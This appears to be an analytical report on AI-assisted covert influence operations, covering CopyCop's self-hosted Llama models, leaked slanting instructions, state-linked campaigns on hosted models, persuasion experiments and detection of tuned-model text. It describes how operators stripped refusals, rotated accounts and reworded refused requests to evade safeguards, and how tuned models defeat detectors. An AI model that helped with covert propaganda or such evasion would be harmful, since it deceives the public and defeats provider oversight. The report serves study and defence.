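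Recorded Future names two derivatives of Meta's Llama 3 8B as likely candidates for the model Dougan used. Dougan had mentioned a version of Llama, and an article from February 2025 contained model output that put its knowledge cutoff at January 2023. Meta lists March 2023 for Llama 3 8B, which is close, though the cutoff dates in models' output are often wrong. The company then chose the two most popular derivatives that fitted Dougan's description. A Llama 3 derivative is plausible, but these two are little more than a guess, because popularity is weak evidence of what one person installed.

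Recorded Future also mistakenly calls the base model Llama 3.1 at one point, although both derivatives are built on the earlier Llama 3. A later test on CopyCop's French articles supported Llama 3, but the results also fit models from Mistral.

The makers of both candidate models fine-tuned them to remove refusals. The claim that CopyCop uses a "tuned Llama" is therefore easy to misread, because even confirming that it uses one of these models would not be evidence that the model was fine-tuned to hold different values.

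VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, reported in 2025 that CopyCop's operators used AI tools to rewrite press articles for their sites. This is independent evidence of the rewriting, but VIGINUM named no model or provider, so its report doesn't show that the model was open-weight.

### Dougan's request to TASS

The best evidence that anyone at CopyCop wanted a model retrained to carry a Russian worldview comes from Dougan. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he complained that there were "no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news" and said models needed training from the Russian perspective. He also said he had asked TASS, the Russian state news agency, for access to its articles so that he could fine-tune Western models on them.

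Taken at face value, these remarks suggest that he did not yet have a tuned model he was happy with. There is no public evidence that TASS agreed or that he later trained one. His audience in Moscow might also have been able to help him, so he had a reason to stress both the problem and his own plans.

He could certainly have fine-tuned a model, since that takes only a few thousand articles and a few dollars of computing. TASS also publishes many of its articles online, so a refusal would hardly have stopped him. But the ease of tuning doesn't show that he did it, particularly when he could already get what he wanted with a prompt.

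Files from his server, such as an adapter or a set of training examples, would settle the question. Without those files, researchers could look for CopyCop articles that take Moscow's side even though their leaked instructions are neutral. They could also look for TASS's stock phrases in articles whose original sources didn't contain them.

### What the leaked instructions show

The network's French articles offer a partial check. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) compares 2,646 of them with 2,385 articles on similar subjects from the mainstream French press. The network's articles, a collection named PROPAGIA, come from 84 of its sites and cover December 2024 to December 2025.

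They used a language model to search PROPAGIA for leaks, meaning traces of the operator's instructions or of the model's replies that had ended up in print. It found leaks on 50 of the 84 sites and sorted them into three groups:

- 115 articles contained comments about the task, such as a note that the original article didn't mention Emmanuel Macron;
- 81 had the model claiming an assigned identity, usually that of an expert with more than 30 years of experience;
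- 42 contained stray English.

Those 238 articles make up 9% of the collection, but some are much better evidence than others. Most of the 81 claimed identities come from a single site. The stray English includes an invitation to subscribe and receive new posts by email. This is standard wording for a sign-up box on WordPress, which CopyCop's sites generally use, so some of the 50 sites may be on the list because of their web software. Nobody checked the search against human-labelled articles, so all the totals are approximate. The comments about the task are the strongest evidence, because they are hard to explain unless a model wrote the articles.

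In one article, about Jeffrey Epstein, the model had left a checklist of ten instructions with a report on how it had followed each one. Five were ordinary rewriting instructions:

- extract the article's text;
- rewrite it in French;
- change the wording but keep the substance and the people;
- leave out any mention of other media;
- add nobody who wasn't in the original.

The other five were political. The model had to condemn Macron, Zelensky and Ukraine's military leadership, write positively about Vladimir Putin and, if the original mentioned the French economy, focus on its problems.

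The checklist is direct evidence that the operators wrote the slant into the instructions. The model's output described condemnations of Macron and Zelensky as "added", and operators with a model tuned to Moscow's line would have had less need to ask for them. Instructions like these would also explain some odd articles elsewhere in the collection, such as a story about thefts of expensive bicycles that accuses Macron's government of worsening France's economic situation by ignoring the problem.

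Measurements across the whole collection fit the checklist to some extent:

| Measure | PROPAGIA | Mainstream press |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences containing a quotation | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Objectivity score | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Subjectivity score | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Articles sharing more than half their sentences with another article | about 10% | 2.5% |

Icard and colleagues take this agreement as evidence that the instructions shaped the articles, but the match is loose. An article can quote a minister without mentioning other media, and a model that paraphrases a news story may well drop quotations anyway. PROPAGIA scored lower for objectivity in 19 of 20 topics, and the exception was the topic with the article containing the checklist.

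The comparison also does not separate the effect of machine writing from the effect of propaganda, as Icard and colleagues acknowledge. A better control would have the suspected models rewrite the same news stories with no political instructions. If those versions also contained fewer quotations and more opinion, less of the difference would be due to the instructions.

None of this rules out tuning. Only one article contains the full checklist, so we can't conclude from it that the operators used the same ten instructions everywhere. The 115 comments show that they gave the model instructions on many other occasions, but more than 90% of the articles contain no detected leak. The operators may have both tuned a model and given it instructions, or used different models for different sites.

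The public collection covers most of the year after Dougan's request to TASS, so it could provide a simple test of whether he carried out his plan. If the operators switched to a retargeted model during 2025, the political instructions in the leaks should have become shorter or rarer while the articles stayed just as slanted. If the instructions stayed the same, he probably never switched.

### Chinese police and GoLaxy

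The other main lead comes from China. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025, the user asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but later that month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found matching hashtags and memes online, but its own models did not appear to have generated them.

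Another of the user's reports said that teams in their province had experimented with two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, as well as YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this. Its summary of the case refers to the use of locally deployed models, although the user's report described only experiments. Officials writing to their superiors may also exaggerate how modern their methods are.

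The campaign went ahead without ChatGPT, but that doesn't prove it used an open-weight model instead. The posts could have come from another hosted service or from human writers. One of the user's reports claimed that 300 operators in the province worked on influence operations, more than enough to write posts by hand. Even if the teams did use Qwen or DeepSeek, nothing in the case suggests that they retrained either model.

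In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, about a system for running realistic fake accounts. Press reports linked the system to a DeepSeek model. GoLaxy denied running such a network. The documents may describe a product the company hoped to sell, and they don't establish which model, if any, wrote posts that people saw.

### Campaigns that stayed with hosted models

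Rybar used ChatGPT despite having money and a large audience, including about 1.4 million subscribers to its main Telegram channel. OpenAI banned accounts that had written posts for Rybar in Russian, English and Spanish, along with batches of comments that appeared under apparently unrelated accounts on X and Telegram. One user also asked ChatGPT to translate or edit proposals for interference campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious of which had an annual budget of up to $600,000. That budget would easily cover the cost of running an open-weight model.

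Other Russian operations used ChatGPT for only a small part of their work. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. ChatGPT wrote the promotional posts, but the text on the institute's website came from other sources. OpenAI checked 36 articles attributed to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

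Some of the site's other text was apparently machine-translated from a Slavic language. An article about Germany's "traffic-light coalition" called it the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light. An assessor who knew only that the campaign used AI might wrongly conclude that a slanted model had written the whole site.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes one Russian and one Iranian case. The Russians ran a front organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that they used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Local employees, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, produced much of the centre's published research.

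The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases OpenAI did not see its models producing the campaign's content. The operators may have written it themselves or used another model, and OpenAI has no direct way of knowing which.

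The Iranian operation relied more heavily on ChatGPT for its published work. It invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen outlets. Antoniuk reports that the operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles and write pitches to editors. They also generated comments in English and Persian.

The best-documented local-language campaigns from 2026 ran on Claude, although such campaigns might seem the most likely to use a specially tuned model. Anthropic (2026) describes one operator in the Gaibandha District of Bangladesh who produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories in Bengali. The material supported the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024, and the operator wanted it to be simple enough for villagers to understand. The operator used a custom program to request the material in fixed batches and rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid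 limits and detection.

Other operators used Claude for much more than writing. One, whose account was linked to a technology company in Istanbul, used it to build a platform for managing about a thousand fake accounts and targeting voters in all 222 of Malaysia's constituencies. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used it to prepare pro-Russian radio content, draft employment contracts and score staff articles. An 8-billion-parameter model like the ones CopyCop probably uses can rewrite a news story, but it would struggle with much of this work.

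These operators also made a slant last without fine-tuning. Anthropic reports that some kept their political doctrine in text files and reused the text almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. An account linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates had a master file that gave Claude the mission of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood each time. Members of a network aligned with the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, shared an AI agent, and one of them loaded the group's founding doctrine into the agent's memory.

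Such files save operators from having to explain the ideology again in each session, much as a retargeted model would. Operators can also move a file to another model if they lose their accounts.

### Two networks of fake news sites

The closest counterpart to CopyCop that used a hosted model is a network that Anthropic traced to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The network used Claude to rewrite and invent news for about 70 fake local outlets, and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. LKM served paying clients and supported different sides in different places. It sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences.

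A model tuned to one worldview would have suited this business poorly, because the agency would have needed a separate tuned model for each client and position. With prompts, it could change sides from one article to the next. CopyCop always supports Moscow and does not need to change sides, but its operators also used prompts for at least some articles.

Both networks wanted their models to return each article as JSON, a structured format that publishing software can read. LKM's instructions to Claude specified the structure and exact character limits. CopyCop's model sometimes failed to return JSON and produced a message asking what the user wanted, which the software then published. Recorded Future suggests that removing the model's refusals may have made it worse at following instructions. The model's small size is another likely cause, and careless programming is also possible.

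The errors also show that nobody read the articles carefully before they went online. Reviewers account for most of the writing cost in Musser's model, so skipping them makes sense for sites that mainly need filler. The mistakes are therefore partly a result of how CopyCop worked, not just of its choice of an open-weight model.

Because LKM used Claude, Anthropic could connect about 70 apparently independent sites to a single operator account and ban that account. CopyCop has no such account, so although researchers exposed it through its web hosting and its published mistakes, they could not switch off its model.

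### How much self-hosted use goes unreported

OpenAI's reports from October 2025 to October 2026 describe at least nine covert operations that used ChatGPT for some of their work, and Anthropic describes nine that used Claude. By comparison, CopyCop is the only likely case of an operation hosting its own model. Nobody can monitor private servers, so these counts don't show what share of covert operations host their own models.

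A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose h is the chance that an operation on a hosted model appears in a public report, and s is the chance that outsiders identify a self-hosted model. Then

true ratio of hosted to self-hosted operations = reported ratio × s / h

Reported operations using hosted models outnumber those using self-hosted models by 18 to 1, but nobody knows how much more likely hosted operations are to be discovered. The two kinds would be equally common if hosted operations were 18 times as likely to be discovered, while hosted operations would outnumber self-hosted ones by six to one if they were only three times as likely. The reported ratio is also very fragile because it rests on one confirmed case of self-hosting, and a second would halve it.

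The Chinese case suggests that the gap in detection is large. OpenAI learned about the local models only because someone used ChatGPT to edit confidential reports. If that person had used Qwen for the editing too, OpenAI would have seen nothing. A provider also sees only part of a mixed operation, so some of the 18 may have used open-weight models without the provider knowing.

The bias doesn't explain everything, though. Many operators go to considerable trouble to keep using hosted models. Russian and Iranian users hide their location with VPNs to get around the companies' location bans, and some of Anthropic's users reworded requests after Claude refused them. Much of this effort would be pointless if a private model were as good and as convenient.

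Exposure doesn't always stop operators from returning to OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that a Russian operation the company had exposed in October 2024 tried to use its models again, with content aimed at Africa and the UK. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two more groups of accounts, probably from China, that used its models even though Chinese developers publish some of the best open-weight models.

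Politology, a Russian organisation with roots in the Wagner Group, may have used two hosted services. Anthropic links it to the radio operation in the Central African Republic, and Antoniuk reports that OpenAI saw signs of a connection to the Social Research Center. With that much experience, Politology could easily have set up a private model.

This is good evidence that capable operators often prefer hosted models, but it can't show how many have left them. Operators who return after a ban appear in the provider's records again, but those who switch to a private model don't, so the records would contain plenty of returning users even if most operators had moved to open-weight models.

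CopyCop's mistakes are an unreliable guide to what other campaigns will reveal. Researchers could link its articles to a small self-hosted model partly because the articles kept including the model's own messages. A network with a better model or an attentive editor would leave fewer of these messages in, and Icard and colleagues warn that their absence doesn't prove that people wrote the text. CopyCop probably used Llama 3 models, which date from 2024. An operator starting in late 2026 could download a far more capable model and would be less likely to make the same mistakes.

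## Whether slanted models change people's minds

In paid experiments, a few minutes of conversation with a language model can noticeably shift people's political opinions. In the best test of a covertly slanted chatbot in everyday use, the effect was about a tenth as large. Most known influence operations also reach few people.

### The largest experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants discussed a political issue with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular position. The 707 issues covered subjects such as healthcare, immigration and tax. Participants could stop after two turns and still get paid, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes.

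Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect is the difference in average final rating between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. It was 8.6 points for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and 11.8 for the March 2025 version.

A conversation with GPT-4o moved people's opinions by about 10 points, compared with about 7 for a 200-word message written by the same model. Most influence operations publish posts and articles, so the lower figure is more relevant to them.

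Models prompted to give facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models prompted only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, less than the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o.

In all of these conversations, researchers prompted the model to take a particular side. The results therefore don't show whether a model fine-tuned to hold a position would argue for it better than a prompted one.

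### What a point means

An average shift of nine points could mean that everyone changed sides or that nobody did, so it can't be read as 9% of people switching. If everyone starts at 40 and moves to 49, nobody crosses the midpoint, but if everyone starts at 45 and moves to 54, they all do. The same average could also come from 18% of people moving 50 points while the rest don't move.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report the effect of conversations about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, in two ways. One openly persuasive conversation moved Americans by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or about 12% of its length. But it changed the share who supported a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Few Americans have firm views on the subject, so many participants were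 probably close to the line between supporting the payment and not supporting it.

Opinions in a survey are also easier to change than behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by some of the same researchers as the British experiments, did find sizable effects on political behaviour, but the behaviour was signing petitions, which takes much less effort than voting.

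### Training a small model to persuade

In the British study, persuasion training raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could deploy highly persuasive models.

That conclusion needs some qualification, because the gain came from adding a reward model, not from fine-tuning. The reward model is a second model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. Llama wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the reward model picked one. This added 2.3 points on average across the 8-billion-parameter Llama and a much larger Llama model. Fine-tuning Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the researchers' first experiment raised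 the effect by only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance.

The reward model was a version of GPT-4o, a hosted model, that the researchers had fine-tuned on more than 56,000 conversations. So the laptop-sized model matched GPT-4o's persuasiveness only with the help of a hosted model. Running the whole system privately would require an open-weight reward model and suitable data to train it. A well-funded group could manage this, but it is a much bigger project than training a LoRA adapter. The results also give no evidence that ordinary fine-tuning, which can give a model a worldview, makes it more persuasive.

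An operator may not need persuasion training, because newer open-weight models are already persuasive. In a separate survey experiment, Velez and colleagues found that one conversation with DeepSeek V3.2 shifted views on basic income by 0.56 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely opinions vary). Claude Sonnet 5, a hosted model, shifted them by 0.82.

### Accuracy and lasting effects

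Persuasive models made more false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search check 466,769 claims from the conversations, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. The checking model rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Adding the reward model to Llama lowered its accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

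Falsehoods don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered more, and each additional claim was associated with a shift of about 0.3 points in people's views. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training made 22 claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate, and shifted people's views by 15.9 points.

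A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect. At that rate, a 10-point shift would shrink to about 4 points. The effect might fade faster during an election campaign, when people hear more from the other side.

### A Russian-linked site before and after AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied text from a real campaign, published on DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia that worked much like CopyCop's sites. Until September 2023, the site mostly copied articles from outlets such as RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and The Gateway Pundit, a partisan American site. It then began using a language model to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. One article named the model as GPT-3, which is hosted, and leaked notes show that at least some of the slant came from instructions to the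 model.

After DC Weekly switched to AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before the switch, and it covered a wider range of topics. The researchers had no similar site without AI for comparison, so other changes at DC Weekly may explain part of the increase.

To test persuasion, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the main argument. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. This fits with *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), which found that GPT-3 could write highly persuasive propaganda.

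On this evidence, AI helped the operators produce more articles but did not make each one more persuasive. Ten articles per period is a small sample, however, and people paid to read an article probably read it more closely than people who come across it online.

DC Weekly's biggest successes also came from invented stories rather than its routine output. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated its false claim that Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

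### Eight weeks with a covertly slanted chatbot

The main experiment by Velez and colleagues is the closest test of how people are affected by using a slanted chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states. After four weeks of normal use, some participants got a version with hidden instructions to argue against their views on basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Others kept the ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

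| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The one-point change is too small to distinguish from zero, although the shift on the full set of questions was just statistically significant.

Lack of exposure explains only part of the tenfold gap. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants with the slanted version never saw it mentioned, although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When they adjusted for exposure, the estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The rest of the gap arises because only roughly half the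 participants received the arguments.

The message was weaker partly because it was shorter. The sentences that mentioned basic income totaled a median of 54 words in the slanted conversations, compared with 212 in the open one. Some of the slanted conversations' effect had probably also faded by the final survey, whereas the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately.

Participants who used the slanted version were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Someone who runs a slanted chatbot can use it to argue more forcefully, but may lose users.

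Velez and colleagues used a prompt and a single issue, so they did not test a model with a whole worldview in its weights. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) comes closer. Its 300 American participants either discussed moral dilemmas with a model that had a fixed moral outlook or were in a control group, then answered questions about policies such as gun control. With about 100 people in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so this one would probably miss an effect as small as the one from eight weeks of hidden persuasion.

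### Multiplying reach by effect

A simple estimate of a campaign's immediate effect is

people who change sides = audience × share who read × share of readers who change sides

Suppose a Telegram channel has 20,000 followers, 10% of them read a particular post, and 6% of those readers change sides. The post then changes 120 people's minds. If 40% of the effect lasts a month, about 48 of them still hold their new view at that point. The table changes one factor at a time. The effects of 6, 9 and 15.9 points come from the British experiments, and counting each point as 1% of readers changing sides is only a rough assumption.

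| Change to the example | People who change sides at first |
|---|---|
| None | 120 |
| Persuasion training: 9% of readers change sides | 180 |
| Most persuasive combination: 15.9% of readers change sides | 318 |
| Half of the followers read the post | 600 |
| 1.4 million followers, as on Rybar's main channel | 8,400 |
| 172 followers | 1 |

Doubling any factor doubles the result, but audience size can vary far more than persuasive effect. Going from an ordinary small model to the most persuasive combination multiplies the effect by less than three, while the largest audience in the table is more than 8,000 times the size of the smallest.

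These totals are probably too high. The percentages come from conversations, which persuade better than posts, and many followers of a political channel already agree with it. The effects of a campaign's many posts don't simply add up. In the eight-week experiment, people whose earlier conversations offered more openings to bring up basic income received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest openings, but their views shifted no further.

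A tuned model could also reach more people if its posts sounded more local and readers shared them more. Wider reach might matter more than making each post more persuasive, but none of these experiments measured it.

### The Breakout Scale

Researchers who discover a campaign rarely know how many minds it changed, so they often judge how far it spread. Ben Nimmo, who later joined OpenAI, proposed six categories for this in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*:

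| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

Stop News, the Russian operation that returned to ChatGPT after OpenAI exposed it, falls in Category 2 of the scale because it used several platforms but its content did not appear to spread further. It posted on X, YouTube, TikTok and its own websites. Its main X account for Africa had only 172 followers. Its YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared the videos further or that news organisations had cited them.

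OpenAI originally placed the operation in Category 3 because several British websites appeared to be its partners. Researchers, including VIGINUM, later found that the partnerships were probably fake and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to put their material on the sites. An assessor therefore has to check whether a site chose to publish an operation's material before counting its appearance there as a breakout.

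A high category doesn't mean that an operation persuaded many people. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the Iranian operation with seven invented journalists a 4, although many of its articles attracted few comments or shares.

The scale can also miss effective operations. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it suits campaigns that try to go viral but has limits for other kinds. A chatbot that persuaded people in private might never get past Category 1, even if it changed many minds. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that influence can only be measured rigorously by comparing people's behaviour with what they would probably have done otherwise. This standard is sensible but hard to apply to covert campaigns, because investigators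 rarely have a control group.

### Distribution and small audiences

Nimmo argued in 2024 that AI helps operators produce more text and translate it better, but doesn't solve their main problem, which is distribution. KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel* quotes him saying that operators still need to put content in front of people in a way that seems credible. Later cases mostly support him. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that campaigns that placed stories in established outlets appeared to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts.

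The opposing argument is that models can hold low-cost conversations in local languages, which removes a limit that used to protect small audiences. One person would need 1,500 hours to hold 10,000 nine-minute conversations, and a foreign operator might struggle to find anyone fluent enough to do it. A model can hold many of these conversations at once.

Persuading a small number of people can also change the result of a small election. Suppose a local election has 5,000 voters and one candidate is on course to win by 50 votes. If a model talks to 500 of the voters and 9% switch from the leading candidate to the runner-up, the margin changes by 90 votes and the runner-up wins. If only 40% of those switches last until the vote, the margin changes by 36, which is not enough to change the result.

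But the operator still has to persuade one voter in ten to spend nine minutes talking to a chatbot about politics, and the people in the experiments were paid to do so. For most covert campaigns, distribution remains the bigger obstacle. This is less true for an operator that already has an audience, such as a party with a popular app or a government that controls which chatbots its citizens can use. The eight-week experiment suggests that occasional slanted remarks would have little effect even then, but it can't show the effect of years of slanted answers on many subjects.

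All of these experiments used British or American participants, and the conversations were, or appear to have been, in English. The results may not hold for languages such as Bengali or Belarusian, in which a small model probably writes less well. Repeating the single-conversation experiment in one of these languages with an open-weight model would directly test whether small audiences have lost their protection.

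## Detecting text written by a privately tuned model

Commercial detectors often recognise posts by an ordinary language model, but they do no better than guessing once someone has privately tuned that model to write like real users. Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when machine-written posts are rare. Connections between accounts or websites are often better evidence, because many of them don't depend on a post's wording.

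### How text detectors work

A trained classifier is usually a small language model that learns from labelled examples of human and machine text. It doesn't need the weights of the model that wrote the text, but it works best when some of its examples come from that model. An investigator looking at anonymous posts rarely has such examples.

Probability-based tests measure how predictable a text is. The detector runs the text through a language model and looks up the probability that the model gave to each token. The simplest score is the average over all n tokens:

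L = (1/n) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

Models tend to choose tokens they rate as likely, while people are less predictable, so a high likelihood score L suggests that a machine wrote the text. Fast-DetectGPT, a more refined test, compares the probabilities of the actual tokens with those of other tokens the model could have chosen at the same points. These tests need few examples, but ideally they use the model that generated the text, because another model would give the same tokens different probabilities. If that model is private, the investigator has to use a stand-in.

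Binoculars uses two public reference models and needs no access to the model that generated the text. It divides how surprising the text is to one model by an expected level, which is how surprising the other model's predictions are to the first. This corrects for subject matter, since an odd topic makes any text surprising. A lower ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text. In an invented example, two texts on the same topic have an expected surprise of 3.0. The machine-written text scores 2.4, a ratio of 0.8, and the human-written text scores 3.3, a ratio of 1.1.

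All three methods produce a score, so somebody has to choose a cut-off. A stricter cut-off causes fewer false alarms but misses more machine-written text.

### What tuning does to detection

Dawkins and colleagues tuned four base models to write like ordinary Twitter users. They used the base models and tuned versions of each to generate 505,159 English posts on 11 divisive topics, including abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine, and compared them with 11,000 real tweets from before March 2022.

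The researchers first tested eight detectors under favourable conditions. The probability-based tests used the generating model itself where its weights were available. The classifier, which was trained on thousands of labelled posts from that model, did best. The researchers then tested four off-the-shelf detectors, including the commercial service GPTZero, that had no information about the generating model.

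In the table, "caught" is the share of machine-written posts that a detector flags when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 1% of human posts. Half the posts in each test were human, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The tuned models were trained on 2,000 tweets.

| Generating model | Classifier: accuracy | Classifier: caught | GPTZero: accuracy | GPTZero: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.0% | 98.8% | 82.2% | 47.6% |
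| Llama 3.2 1B, tuned | 83.8% | 40.1% | 49.8% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.2% | 100% | 91.2% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 80.3% | 26.9% | 49.9% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.7% | 100% | 97.1% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, tuned | 74.1% | 14.4% | 49.9% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.9% | 100% | 94.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-4o, tuned | 71.6% | 12.9% | 49.4% | 0.5% |

The classifier reached 80% accuracy on the tuned Llama 3 8B, but it caught only about a quarter of that model's posts at a 1% false-alarm rate. It was trained on labelled examples from the same private model, which a real investigator would almost never have. None of the off-the-shelf detectors caught more than 5% of any tuned model's posts at that rate.

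The best-case figures slightly understate detection accuracy in one respect. The researchers removed links and mentions of other users from every post because the tuned models wrote unconvincing ones. When they left these in, the classifier's accuracy on tuned GPT-4o rose from 71.6% to 79.2%.

A defender who suspects a particular base model could tune a copy of it and study the output. Dawkins and colleagues tested this idea under conditions that favored the defender, using models tuned from the same base on different amounts of the same tweets. Classifiers trained on the output of one such model were right 67% to 78% of the time, usually 7 to 9 points less than classifiers trained on the generating model's own output. Classifiers trained on the untuned models' output were right only 50% to 56% of the time.

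The researchers conclude that detection isn't feasible without the exact tuned model. That is fair for single posts, but classifiers trained on text from closely related models did detect a real signal. It is unknown how much of that signal would remain if the defender also had to guess the training data, because all the tuned models were trained on the same collection of tweets.

People did little better. Of 250 paid participants, the 130 who judged a mix of real tweets and tweets by ordinary GPT-4o were right 61.2% of the time, and the 120 who judged real tweets and tweets by the tuned version were right 53.9% of the time. These figures exclude 94 participants who had mistaken obviously machine-written check tweets, such as one beginning "As an AI assistant", for human ones. Participants expected machines to write formally and overuse emojis and hashtags, but those clues misled them about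 the tuned model.

This experiment tested a change of style, not ideology, because the training tweets were on random topics and the researchers set each post's stance in the prompt. It doesn't show that a slanted model is hard to detect. Graham and colleagues trained most of their slanted models on answers written by Claude, and those models may well sound as machine-like as they did before tuning. A model trained on real partisans' posts could pick up their style along with their views. To separate the effects of style and slant, researchers could tune copies of a model on slanted and neutral text in the same style and run the same detectors on both.

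### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose one post in 1,000 is machine-written, and a detector catches 90% of these posts but also wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. Out of 100,000 posts, it flags 90 of the 100 machine-written posts and 999 of the 99,900 human-written ones. Only 90 of its 1,089 flags, or about 8%, are correct.

More generally, if p is the share of posts that are machine-written, c the share of those that the detector catches and f its false-alarm rate, then

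share of flags that are right = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

The table applies this formula to the example and to two of the results for tuned Llama 3 8B, all with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Detector | Caught | Flags that are right if 1 post in 1,000 is machine-written | Flags that are right if 1 in 10 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 8% | 91% |
| Best-case classifier | 26.9% | 2.6% | 75% |
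| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.07% | 7% |

When one post in ten is machine-written, the posts GPTZero flags are less likely to be machine-written than posts chosen at random, which would be right 10% of the time. A flag from a detector like this is no evidence that a machine wrote the post.

The other rows show why an investigator should look for suspicious accounts before running a text detector. A detector that is useless across a whole platform can help with a small group of accounts that already look connected, because machine-written posts are probably much more common in that group.

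### Scoring whole accounts

An account provides more evidence for detection than a single post. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) prompted two open-weight models to imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages, then trained classifiers to tell the imitations from the originals. They also tested the classifiers on real AI-run Twitter accounts. They report the results as AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random machine-written example as more suspicious than a random human-written one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

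Their best classifier for this task scored 0.72 on single posts and 0.99 when it averaged its scores over each account's posts. With only 20 posts per account, it reached about 0.97. Averaging works because the classifier's errors on different posts partly cancel out, while its tendency to score machine text higher remains, even if that tendency is weak.

Longer posts are also easier to detect. On the researchers' own test data, one classifier's AUC rose from 0.92 for posts of up to 50 characters to 0.99 for those over 150. Its AUC was at least 0.93 in every language except Chinese, where it was 0.73.

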